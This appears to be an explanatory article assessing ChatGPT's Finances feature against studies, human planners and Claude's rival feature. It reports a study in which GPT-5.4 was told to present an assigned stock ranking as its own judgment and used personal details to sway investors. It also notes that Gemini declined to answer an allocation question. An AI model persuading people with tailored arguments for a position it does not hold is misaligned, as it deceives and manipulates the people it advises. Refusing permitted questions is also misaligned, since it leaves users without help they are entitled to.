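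Rebalancing didn't improve, even though the prompt included the person's holdings and a question about whether to move money between them. The prompt didn't include a target mix, however, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a user supplied one.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the academic prompt's assumptions, instructions and framing rather than its extra numbers. When the researchers added the same financial details to the respondents' own requests, recommended spending after a job loss barely changed, and 92% of retirement withdrawals were still at or below 4%. This matters for Finances, which supplies the numbers automatically but leaves the user to write the question.

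A user can include the useful details without writing in academic language. Someone who has just lost a job could say how long they expect to be out of work and ask how much of their savings they can safely spend each month. A retiree could say whether they want to leave money to their children.

### Who asks, and what they are told

The researchers reran the simulation using requests from one group of respondents at a time, keeping the job losses and market returns the same. Differences in the requests led to different amounts of wealth at 60:

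| Whose requests | Compared with | Wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | Equity share 2.9 points lower |
| People who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions | People who got all five right | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | Equity share 1.6 points lower |
| People who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Less saving |

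Finishing with less wealth doesn't always mean the advice was worse. Stocks earn more on average in the simulation, so people who ask for safer investments will tend to finish with less, and may be happy with that. The gap for people new to AI is more worrying because it comes from saving less rather than taking less risk.

The researchers also tested whether the gender gap came from what people asked or from how GPT-5.2 responded to their gender. They took the 83% of requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. With the same label, requests written by women led to an equity share 0.96 percentage points lower than requests written by men. Adding "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" lowered the share by another 0.54 points, regardless of who wrote the request. So about two-thirds of the 1.5-point gap came from the requests and one-third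 from GPT-5.2's response to the stated gender.

Men wrote more about stocks and strategy, and women more about debt and safe accounts, so some difference in the replies is reasonable. Changing the answer to an identical request because of a gender label is harder to justify. GPT-5.2's answers may have reflected an assumption that women are more cautious, or a stereotype from its training data. The same test with race labels found almost no effect.

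In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey applies the two-thirds split to the wealth gap. The researchers say the split covers only one year's advice and can't be used to break down the lifetime gap.

In any one conversation, random variation affects the advice more than gender does. When the researchers sent the same request five times, the recommended equity share typically varied by about 6.5 percentage points, and recommended yearly spending by about $3,200. This variation tends to even out over a lifetime of questions, but a small, consistent bias adds up. Someone about to make a large investment can ask the same question in several new chats to see how much the answers differ.

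### What the simulation leaves out

The study measures what would happen if people followed the advice exactly, every year, for life, but doesn't show whether they would. Its findings on retirement rest on requests from only 132 retired people, and the study included few respondents over 70.

The simulated people can't borrow, buy a home or take out insurance. If GPT-5.2 told someone to pay down a credit card, GPT-5 Mini recorded the payment as ordinary spending, so good advice to pay down a card charging 28% interest would look like a failure to save.

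The simulation also has no workplace retirement plans, so it can't score advice about employer matching contributions, which are often the best return a saver can get. Suppose an employee earns $60,000 and the employer adds 50 cents for every dollar the employee contributes, counting contributions up to 6% of salary. An employee who contributes 3% gets $900 a year from the employer and misses another $900. Contributions usually come out of pay before it reaches the bank, so checking account records usually won't show the problem. Until someone tests ChatGPT on this, it makes sense for users to look up their employer's matching rule and include it in the question.

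## Does access to real accounts make the advice better?

Nobody seems to have published a test comparing the financial advice the same people get with and without their accounts connected. The main support for OpenAI's claim that account data makes ChatGPT's help "more personal and complete" is therefore the two sample replies in its launch announcement. The other evidence comes from studies that gave models other than GPT-5.5 written profiles or invented conversations instead of account data.

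### One request, two replies

Both of OpenAI's replies answer a request for a plan "to save a little bit more in the next few months".

| | Without accounts | With accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Savings target | User picks one, such as $1,500 by August | $500–$750 a month |
| Eating out | Cut takeout from five times a week to two | Spend at most $450 a month |
| Shopping | Wait 48 hours before buying anything over a set amount | Spend at most $300 a month; wait 24 hours over $75 |
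| Subscriptions | Cancel two or three | Cancel one or two, saving $20–$50 a month |
| Earning more | Sell unused things or take on freelance work | No suggestion |
| Expected result | "an extra few hundred dollars/month" | About $705 a month |

The account data clearly improved one part of the advice. Without it, ChatGPT listed subscriptions among the three categories where cuts would help most. The data showed that this user had spent only about $420 on subscriptions and bills in just over three months, so ChatGPT moved them to the bottom of the plan.

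The forecast was less accurate, though. The limits in the connected plan would free only about $240 to $345 a month, so "a few hundred dollars" was closer than $705. A vague estimate is less useful for planning, but it is easier to get right. Each exact amount in the connected reply is one more thing that can be wrong, and a user can't tell from the amount alone whether ChatGPT calculated it or guessed.

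The reply also used little of what connected accounts can provide. It gave a salary and totals for five spending categories, but didn't name any subscriptions. The $110,000 salary may not have come from the accounts, since bank deposits usually show pay after tax.

Anyone could type those six numbers into an ordinary chat. OpenAI compared a reply based on information about the user with one based on almost none, so the example shows the value of the information more than the value of connecting accounts. A fairer test would compare the connected reply with one from a chat where the user had typed in the same six numbers.

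### Personal advice is more persuasive

The closest controlled experiment tested GPT-5.4 with personal profiles. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with GPT-5.4, and then rank them again. The researchers chose companies that an investor could reasonably put in any order. They assigned GPT-5.4 one of the six possible rankings in rotation and told it to defend that ranking as its own judgment.

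For half of the participants, GPT-5.4 also received details such as their age, job, household income and values, and had to connect every reply to at least one fact about their life. Its recommendation and evidence stayed the same. These participants were more likely to change their ranking (59.2%, compared with 35.0% of the others) and moved further towards the ranking GPT-5.4 was defending.

Participants didn't rate GPT-5.4 detectably higher on correctness, trustworthiness or quality, but they reported feeling more influenced (5.2 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale). Matching GPT-5.4's tone to a participant's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings, so the personal content seems to have mattered more than the tone.

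The researchers assigned the rankings in rotation, so tailoring the arguments made people more likely to follow the recommendations without making the recommendations any better. A user who adopts a plan from Finances because it fits their life may also be responding to tailored arguments, which is a reason to be careful with testimonials. The effect could be weaker in Finances, because the researchers told GPT-5.4 to argue for one position throughout.

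A model with more information about someone can also use it in answers that don't need it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned a user's background as a retired police officer when answering a basic question about GDP. In other examples from the study, models answered neutral questions with personal advice. These were older models from other companies, and the fault is mostly a nuisance.

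### What account data can and cannot show

Connected accounts cover a user's income, spending, balances and debts fairly well, but goals and timing hardly at all.

| What a good answer needs | What connected accounts show | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Deposits | Pay before tax; retirement contributions taken from pay |
| Balances and debts | Balances in linked accounts | Unlinked accounts, private loans, some interest rates |
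| Spending | Shop, date and amount | The reason for a purchase; older transactions |
| A partner's money | Activity in linked joint accounts | The partner's own accounts; how the couple splits costs |
| Goals and timing | Hints, such as regular transfers to savings | What the money is for and when the user needs it |
| Tolerance for loss | At most, past trades | How the user would feel about losing a third of their savings |
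| Job security | Pay received so far | Whether the pay will continue |

ChatGPT can easily misread joint accounts. Suppose a woman takes home $5,000 a month, and she and her partner each put $1,500 into a joint account for rent and food. She connects her own account and the joint one. If ChatGPT treats all $3,000 of the joint spending as hers and ignores her partner's deposit, it will conclude that she has $2,000 a month left for everything else, when she has $3,500. A financial memory about the shared rent should help, but she would need to mention the food as well.

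In NYU's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts*, Rosanna Bellini, an assistant professor at the university, warns that connecting joint and custodial accounts can expose a spouse's or child's finances without their consent.

Even perfect account data can leave out the facts that matter most to the advice. OpenAI suggests asking, "How much cash should I keep in checking?" Two people might both earn $5,000 a month, spend $4,000 and have $16,000 in the bank, but one is a teacher with a permanent job and a partner who could cover the bills, while the other is a contractor whose only client is leaving in March. Four months of spending is plenty for the teacher and may be too little for the contractor. Their bank records could look identical until April, after the client has left.

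### The same person, asked twice

*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) found that models' investment recommendations depended mostly on how much risk clients said they were willing to take. Age, income, investment horizon and the need for ready cash made little difference. If ChatGPT behaves similarly, connecting more accounts would mostly add facts that barely affect how it divides a portfolio.

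People don't describe their own attitude to risk very consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used an American survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 to choose one of four statements, ranging from being willing to take substantial financial risks to being unwilling to take any. In 2009, 41% chose a different statement than they had in 2007.

The researchers gave seven models the profiles of 800 of these households, with each household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets. They asked the models what percentage of the financial assets should be in stocks, once with the 2007 answer about risk and once with the 2009 answer. Everything else stayed at its 2007 value. The models had no connected accounts, but such accounts could supply much of the profile.

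| Model | Average change in equity share, all households | Average change when the risk answer differed | Average change when asked the same thing twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 points | 32.2 points | 1.0 point |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 points | 34.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Five models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral | 10.5–16.3 points | 24.1–35.1 points | 0.6–4.2 points |

If someone with $100,000 invested answered one question differently, GPT-6.1 Sol would recommend moving an average of about $32,000 into or out of stocks. The financial crisis between the two surveys may have changed some people's real attitudes. But the advice changed by a similar amount, 11 to 18 points on average, when the researchers used data from a laboratory study that asked people about risk twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between.

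Some of this movement is appropriate, because a person who has truly become more cautious should usually hold less in stocks. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues treated each answer as a mixture of real attitude and random noise:

*λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²)*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between people's two answers, 0.47, and *R²* is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts in the profile predict, 0.21. The result, *λ*, is about 0.33, so when an answer moves by one level, an adviser should move its estimate of the client's attitude by only about a third of a level.

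By this standard, the models changed their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as they should have. That estimate is less certain than the changes themselves because it assumes, for instance, that the whole difference between 2007 and 2009 was noise. With a much higher assumed reliability of 0.8, six models still changed their advice 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as they should have, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed its advice by about the right amount.

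The problem was worst for younger people. Changing the answer moved the advice by an average of 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. This was partly because younger people changed their answers more often and partly because the models set a lower ceiling on stocks for older clients. (So these models did take some account of age, more than Ross and Lo's findings might suggest.)

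### One question that nearly fixed it

Bakshi and colleagues tried three ways to make the advice steadier. The simplest was to tell the model that answers about risk are unreliable. This made the advice change less for most models, but it moved cautious clients towards a generic middle portfolio. People who had said they would take no financial risk were advised to hold an average of 22% in stocks instead of 4%, though some of them may have meant what they said.

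The researchers also gave the models the answers each participant in the laboratory study gave to three more questions about how likely they were to make particular investments. The advice changed less for most models, but it also differed less between people and became more cautious overall.

Asking the client to explain a changed answer worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, the model received the client's previous answer and a new one that differed by one level. When the adviser didn't ask about the change, the recommended equity share shifted by an average of 33.5 points. When the adviser asked and the client said they had picked the wrong statement, the shift fell to 1.9 points. When the client instead confirmed that they had changed their mind, the advice shifted slightly more than it did without the question.

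This was close to a best case, because the scripted clients gave perfectly clear replies and the researchers supplied the question, which a chatbot may not ask on its own. But putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so users can provide the same information themselves. Someone asking Finances about their investments could write, "Last year I said I could accept average risk. I'm more nervous this month because of the news, but my plans haven't changed."

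### Can a model use what it remembers?

Financial memories can supply what accounts leave out only if ChatGPT saves the right things and uses them properly. *FINPERMA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in systems other than Finances, using 2,994 questions about 276 invented investors. The investors were based partly on surveys of Chinese retail investors, and the models were chosen as typical of financial advice in the Chinese market.

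Each investor had conversations with an adviser across five to eight events, such as a market crash or a personal upheaval. The investors mostly revealed their preferences indirectly, through trades, worries and questions. Most test questions had six options, so random guessing would get about 17% of those right.

Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max took the test with several kinds of memory:

| What the model could use | Overall score |
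|---|---|
| No history | 18.2% |
| Extracted facts or a profile (three systems) | 32.0–38.3% |
| Search that retrieved relevant passages (two systems) | 40.3–40.6% |
| The full conversations | 43.6% |

Every model did better with the full history. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in ChatGPT's paid plans for part of 2026, rose from 23.3% to 40.1%, but that was the lowest full-history score of the seven models. Compared with the others, it was especially prone to reading too much into a single clue and relying on outdated information. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 came first with 46.9%, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark's makers also work at Alibaba.

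These scores understate the models' performance, because the totals seem to include control questions for which the models had no history to draw on. On questions asked partway through an investor's history, Qwen3.7-Max scored 53.4% with the full conversations, which is still poor for a model that had access to everything the investor had said.

The comparison between types of memory is more relevant to Finances. MemOS, one of the profile systems, did about as well as the full history on factual recall (about 28% versus 27%) but worse on questions about the investor's changing preferences (32% versus 53%). Wang and colleagues conclude that condensing a conversation tends to keep the facts but lose the signs of what a person wants.

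Mem0, another of the profile systems, trailed the full history by 8 points on ordinary questions and by 13 points right after a major event, when the client's profile most needed updating. All the models also did worse with investors whose history didn't fit a familiar type.

OpenAI describes financial memories as "key details" such as goals and obligations, which sounds more like a profile than a full record of conversations. It hasn't explained how ChatGPT selects them, and ChatGPT may have other ways to use earlier chats. If the same weakness applies, ChatGPT should remember "I still owe my parents $8,000" well, because it is a plain fact. It might not remember that a user asks about selling whenever the market drops, although an adviser would learn more from that habit about how much risk the user can tolerate.

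Users can get around this by stating the preference outright and asking ChatGPT to save it, along with the date and the reason. They can also check their saved memories on the Finances page after a job change, a divorce or a large loss, and delete anything that no longer applies.

### Connecting accounts or typing the numbers

The best argument for connecting accounts is that people may not know what to mention. Someone who asks where to invest $5,000 may not think to add that they owe $6,000 on a credit card at 28% interest. ChatGPT could find the debt in the connected data and suggest paying it off first. Account data also avoids typing errors and wishful guesses about spending, and it reflects a pay raise or a new loan without the user having to report it.

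More data doesn't guarantee a better recommendation. *AI Financial Advice* found that adding financial details to people's own requests did little to fix GPT-5.2's overly cautious advice after a job loss and in retirement.

Connecting accounts could even make some omissions more likely. Suppose a user connects a checking account with $4,000 and a credit card with a $5,000 balance at 24% interest, but not the savings account where she keeps $30,000. ChatGPT finds little spare cash and recommends paying $250 a month toward the card, which would take 26 months and cost about $1,450 in interest. She could pay off the card today from her savings. If she had typed out her finances, she would probably have mentioned the $30,000. After connecting her accounts, she might assume ChatGPT already knew about it, and the exact balances in its reply would make that easier to believe. No study has measured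 how often this happens.

On the available evidence, connecting accounts probably helps most with questions that transactions can answer, such as where the user's money went. It probably helps least with deciding how much risk to take, where a short conversation about the user's plans and fears is likely to help more than linking another account.

Users can make a rough comparison themselves, because OpenAI says temporary chats don't use connected accounts or memories. Someone facing a large decision could type the main facts into a temporary chat, ask for a plan, and then ask Finances the same question. Small differences mean little, since ChatGPT's answers vary anyway. If the plans differ by hundreds of dollars a month, it's worth asking which balance, transaction or assumption explains the gap.

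## How does the advice compare with that of human planners and other chatbots?

Nobody seems to have compared advice from a human planner and Finances based on the same person's accounts. The published comparisons use invented people and no connected accounts, and several omit the version of ChatGPT tested.

### Five invented households

Kiplinger published the most detailed comparison with human planners on 20 July 2026. The magazine gave five scenarios to chatbots and certified financial planners, then had other experts review the answers. It doesn't specify which model versions it used. The article describes two chatbots' replies to each scenario and includes ChatGPT's in three of the five.

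| Household | Chatbots' main advice | Planner's main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Single, 35, earns $65,000 | Pay off the credit card and save more for retirement | Save just enough to get the employer's full match; look for better pay |
| Married, 45, $250,000 saved | Mostly stocks, in a target-date fund or a mix of index funds | About 80% stocks, in a form the couple can stick with |
| Married, 55, $400,000 saved, two children in college | Gemini: work a year or two longer. Claude: roughly on track | On track; cut tuition before retirement savings |
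| Married, 65, $1 million saved | ChatGPT: withdraw 4% and adjust. Gemini: delay one Social Security claim | Withdraw 3–3.5%, with savings divided by when the couple will need them |
| Married, 75, $1.5 million and a house | ChatGPT: set money aside for long-term care. Claude: check state estate taxes | Plan which accounts the children inherit; consider giving earlier |

Kiplinger concluded that the chatbots' advice was mostly sound and followed common planning guidelines. It mainly criticized them for rarely asking follow-up questions and paying little attention to how people behave with money. The article doesn't mention any follow-up questions from the planners either, but they sometimes considered what had caused a client's situation. Valerie Rivera, who advised the 35-year-old, took the $1,200 card balance as a sign that expenses were exceeding income, while ChatGPT treated it as a debt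 to pay off.

ChatGPT made one clear factual error, telling the 75-year-old that the federal estate tax limit would later fall. It correctly said that a married couple can leave $30 million tax-free, but Congress made that higher limit permanent in 2025. ChatGPT had apparently combined the new law's figure with the old law's expiry date. The error wouldn't have hurt this couple, whose $2.25 million estate is far below the limit either way, but a couple with $25 million might have rushed to give money away. Claude's warning about state estate taxes was more useful to this couple, because a few states tax estates worth as little as $1 million.

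### Retiring on $1 million

The 65-year-old wants to retire within a year, along with a spouse of the same age. They have no pensions, and the spouse will get Social Security based on the 65-year-old's earnings. They ask for an income plan that includes when to claim Social Security.

| Adviser | First-year withdrawal | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $40,000 | Rises with inflation; 5–10% more after strong markets, about 10% less after weak ones |
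| Gemini | $60,000–$70,000 | Falls to 2–3% of savings once the higher earner claims Social Security at 70 |
| Juan HernandezAriano, planner | $30,000–$35,000 | Comes from four "buckets", with more in stocks for later years |

ChatGPT's plan is easy to apply. With 3% inflation, the couple would normally withdraw $41,200 in the second year, but they could withdraw up to about $45,300 after a strong market and would cut back to about $37,100 after a bad one. ChatGPT also suggested putting 20% to 30% of the savings into an annuity if they preferred a monthly check.

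Gemini told the lower earner to claim Social Security as soon as the couple retired and the higher earner to wait until 70 for a bigger benefit. This is common advice for couples in which both spouses have work records, but someone who qualifies only through a spouse's earnings can't collect until that spouse claims. Unless the lower earner also has a work record, this couple would get no Social Security for about four years and would have to live on withdrawals alone. Kiplinger's review of the answers doesn't mention this problem.

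The planner's answer also contains a slip. The article equates his withdrawal rate of 3% to 3.5% with $35,000 to $40,000 a year, but 3% to 3.5% of $1 million is $30,000 to $35,000, as shown in the table. The mistake could be his or the magazine's.

The 55-year-old's case shows how two advisers can reach different verdicts from similar projections. Gemini projected savings of $980,000 by age 65 and called the situation a "tight spot". HernandezAriano said the couple were on track, although his lower assumed return, a little over 6%, would produce only about $950,000 if they kept up their contributions. The difference seems to lie in how much each adviser thought the couple would need. Gemini's target of $1.375 million assumed that they would spend 80% of their current income in retirement, and the article doesn't give the planner's assumption. It helps to ask what spending a verdict of "on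 track" or "behind" assumes, whether it comes from a person or from ChatGPT.

As Kiplinger describes them, none of the replies shows how much this family has left to live on after paying $80,000 a year in tuition from a $140,000 income. Connected accounts could help with calculating this.

### Do planners only sound better?

Kiplinger preferred the planners partly because the chatbots lacked empathy, but people's ratings of advice can depend on its style even when the recommendation is the same. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, showed 285 American adults advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. They rewrote the AI-style version by hand in the other two styles, keeping the facts, numbers and main reasons the same. Participants liked the planner style best, even when nothing identified the source.

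*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that expert-style advice beat AI-style advice on nine of 10 measures. Participants considered the expert-style advice safer and a better fit for the person's situation, although the differences were modest.

Some of the planners' advantage in Kiplinger's test may therefore have come from the way they talk. That could still help clients, since people may be more likely to stick with a plan they feel comfortable with. But a warmer tone wouldn't have supplied the missing follow-up questions or corrected the estate tax error.

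Gies College of Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026) describes an earlier study in which University of Illinois researchers gave both versions the same 21 scenarios. The newer version made fewer arithmetic mistakes and sounded kinder, but it still left out the tax on lottery winnings.

### Seven chatbots, three questions

Swarn Chatterjee and Brenda Cude of the University of Georgia and Gianni Nicolini of Tor Vergata in Rome tested whether different chatbots give different answers to the same question. The *Journal of Financial Planning* published their study in June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), they used the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity during one week in August 2025. The results therefore come from models older than GPT-5.5, and none of the chatbots had account data.

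| Question | Range of answers |
|---|---|
| How much should a family of four with one $100,000 income keep for emergencies? | $19,500–$37,500 |
| How much of $300,000 should a cautious 30-year-old put in stocks? | 15–40%; Gemini declined to answer |
| How much should a retiree withdraw each year? | 4–5% of savings |

Accounts of the last result conflict. Peat (2026) says in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, a University of Georgia article, that all seven chatbots recommended 4%, but White says in *AI Financial Advice May Be More Dangerous Than You Think* that two recommended 5%. Quartz reports that two chatbots gave 5% for some versions of the household and 4% for others, which likely explains the discrepancy.

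The chatbots' figures for emergency savings may be more consistent than their range suggests. A common rule is to keep three to six months of expenses. Three months at $6,500 is $19,500, and six months at $6,250 is $37,500, so the chatbots could have used similar estimates of the family's spending but opposite ends of the rule. The question, as Peat describes it, gave the family's income but not its spending, which connected accounts could provide.

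Depending on the chatbot, the same investor would put as little as $45,000 or as much as $120,000 into stocks. This range is harder to dismiss because the question stated the investor's risk tolerance and, according to White, a 10-year horizon.

The researchers also changed the race and gender of the person in each scenario. Peat reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans than for white men. Chatterjee suggested that a model might be assuming a longer job search for some groups. In the biggest difference Quartz describes, DeepSeek put 75% of the African American man's portfolio in bonds, compared with 30% for the white man and the white woman.

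Neither article says whether the researchers repeated each prompt. Chatbots' answers to the same prompt vary, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 percentage points.

### GPT-5.5 and two rivals

One comparison tests GPT-5.5 specifically, though without account data. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), a study from Bond University in Australia, used descriptions of the same 1,000 invented investors to test GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model was given each description five times and chose among portfolios with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks.

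All three models chose portfolios mainly by the investor's risk tolerance and time horizon, which are the right criteria. GPT-5.5's choices did not detectably vary with gender or ethnicity. Claude's varied with gender, and Gemini chose slightly more cautious portfolios for non-white investors.

This is a good result for GPT-5.5, but the test could easily miss a small bias. The portfolios are 30 percentage points apart, while the effect of a gender label on GPT-5.2's advice in *AI Financial Advice* was about half a point. The investors' profiles were also complete and neatly organized, which real users' questions rarely are.

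The models differed significantly in how much risk they recommended for identical investors. For someone with $100,000, moving from one portfolio to the next shifts $30,000 into or out of stocks. The researchers call this "platform risk", because the advice depends partly on which company's model the investor uses.

Human planners might disagree with each other as much as chatbots do. Kiplinger describes only one planner's answer for each household, and no planners answered the questions in the Georgia or Bond study. The two studies show that chatbots disagree with each other, but not that advice would be more consistent if it came from randomly chosen human planners.

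### What planners say about it

Planners who have commented on Finances tend to accept it for simple tasks. In The Daily Upside's *ChatGPT Can Now Give Advice By Linking to Clients’ Bank Accounts*, published shortly after the launch, Chris Maudlin of AlphaCore Wealth Advisory called it "great from a very basic budgeting and planning standpoint" but said it would always fail on complex needs. He was also predicting how future models will perform, and he gave no test results for the current one.

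Shannon Reid is president of Osaic, a firm with more than 10,000 financial advisers. In *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT* (Cohen, 2026), she says she would love help finding subscriptions she overpays for, but there is "no way" she would give her bank information to an unregulated AI tool. She objects to the lack of regulation and privacy, which is little evidence about whether the answers are right. She also accepts that not everyone needs an adviser at every stage of life.

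These people earn their living from human advice, so they have a reason to stress its advantages. So does the CFP Board, which certifies human planners and whose chief executive told Kiplinger that a human should always be accountable. But the industry also has an interest in AI. Osaic, for example, is experimenting with Claude in its advisers' work.

WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, an NPR report, describes how Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, told an AI model that her husband was joining her firm and asked how they should structure the business. The model confidently recommended an S corporation, then switched to a limited liability company (LLC) as she pressed it and added more facts.

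Changing the advice may have been right, because good advice should respond to new facts, but the first answer should have been a question or at least a conditional recommendation. The two options also overlap, since an LLC can choose to be taxed as an S corporation. Harrison says that without her background knowledge she would have come away with the wrong information. The report doesn't name the model, which may have responded to her prodding as much as to her facts.

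Connected accounts might have supplied some details, such as the firm's income, but probably not how the couple planned to share ownership. A user can reduce the risk by ending a request with "Ask me what you need to know before you answer." This takes a minute and addresses the fault that both Harrison and Kiplinger's reviewers found.

### If the advice is wrong

Andrew Herzog, a certified financial planner, asked in The Daily Upside, "If someone got bad advice, would they sue OpenAI?" OpenAI's disclaimers leave users responsible for their own decisions, but no court seems to have decided whether those disclaimers would hold up for a detailed plan based on someone's own accounts.

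Legal responsibility is clearer with a human adviser than with ChatGPT. A fiduciary who recommends an unsuitable investment has broken a duty to the client, and the client can complain to a regulator or seek compensation. An adviser who uses ChatGPT to prepare a recommendation is still responsible for it.

This protection has limits too. A client would have to show that the advice was unsuitable and that it caused a loss, which is difficult if the advice was merely too cautious. Many people who sell financial products aren't fiduciaries at all times. Still, people who empty a retirement account on a planner's advice have somebody to hold responsible, which they may not if the advice came from ChatGPT.

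### Cost, conflicts and the usual alternative

Human advice is expensive for people with modest savings. Planners commonly charge about 1% of a client's investments each year, which would be $2,500 for Kiplinger's 45-year-old couple. If their $250,000 earned 5% a year before the fee and 4% after it, they would have about $548,000 after 20 years instead of $663,000, ignoring new contributions. A planner could earn back some of that by catching a missed employer match or preventing a panicked sale. People who only want a plan checked can pay some planners by the hour.

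Finances is available on ChatGPT's free plan, and even a paid subscription costs far less than $2,500 a year.

Paying more doesn't guarantee better advice. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* cites an audit by Mullainathan and colleagues, who found that human advisers systematically encouraged clients to buy actively managed funds with higher fees instead of cheap index funds. On $100,000, a 1% fee costs $900 a year more than a 0.1% fee. GPT-5.2, by contrast, put nearly all of its simulated clients' stock holdings in diversified funds.

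Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers' recommendations reflected their own beliefs more than their clients' risk tolerance. GPT-5.5 did better on this in the Bond test, at least when the client's risk tolerance was written out for it. The research on human advisers covers financial advisers in general, many of whom may have been paid by commission, so it doesn't show that a fee-only certified planner would behave the same way.

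Tim de Silva, who co-wrote *AI Financial Advice*, has noted that many people otherwise rely on friends, family or an internet search. A national survey that Kapadia and colleagues cite supports this. Among Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year, 73% had looked online, 35% had asked family and only 32% had consulted a professional.

### What users report

The data company J.D. Power surveyed 4,000 people and found that 40% had used AI to help manage their money in the previous three months. WNYC reports that more than a third of these users said the advice helped them make smarter financial decisions, and a similar share said the same of their bank's advice.

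Kiplinger cites a much more favorable survey by Experian, in which 96% of people who had asked AI a money question called the experience positive. Both results can be true, because an answer can be quick and pleasant without improving a decision. Neither survey measured whether the advice was correct. The largest group of users in J.D. Power's survey was people it calls "overextended", who may have some debt and be slightly over budget. These users have the most to gain from good basic advice, but they are also the least able to absorb the losses from a bad plan.

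A study in *Financial Planning Review* measured people's behavior rather than their opinions of the advice. The Star-Telegram reports that workers who used AI tools were 75% more likely to save for retirement than those who sought no advice, while those who used planners were 181% more likely. These percentages probably compare odds rather than shares of workers, because if more than 36% of workers without advice were saving, a share 181% higher would exceed 100%. If 40% of workers without advice were saving, the odds would mean that about 54% of AI users and 65% of planners' clients were saving.

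The comparison favors planners, but people with money to save are more likely to hire a planner. The study counted automated investing services and chatbots together as AI, so it can't show what ChatGPT contributed. *AI Financial Advice* leaves the comparison with human advisers open.

### Claude's rival feature

Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) announced a similar feature on 5 November. The feature also connects through Plaid and can't move money, but its scope is narrower.

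| | Finances in ChatGPT | Personal Finance in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Plans in the US | Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Pro, Max and Ultra, in beta |
| Accounts | Bank, card, loan and investment | Bank and card |
| Investment questions | Shows holdings and answers questions about them | Not designed to give investment advice |
| Use of finance chats for training | Depends on the user's settings | None for chats in the Personal Finance hub |

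EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026) confirms that Claude can't see investment holdings, so it can't review a portfolio from connected data. But this also keeps the feature mostly to spending and bills, where users can check the answers most easily. Anthropic's examples include finding double charges, adding up a year's card interest and working out how much money will be left before payday. Anthropic tells users to ask which transactions a number is based on and to check important figures with their bank.

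Anthropic's announcement illustrates the feature but gives no accuracy score for its answers, so it offers even less evidence of quality than OpenAI's did. Nobody seems to have published a test that put the same questions to both features. *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026) compares the products and highlights their different privacy settings. Kiplinger and the Bond researchers compared ChatGPT and Claude on the same questions, but without connected accounts.

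A direct test would be fairly easy, because both features get their data through Plaid. A tester could connect the same checking account and card to each, ask both for last month's spending, and compare the answers with the statements. If the totals differed, the most likely reason would be how each product sorts transactions. Matching totals would be less conclusive, since both products would miss any purchase that was missing from the bank's data.
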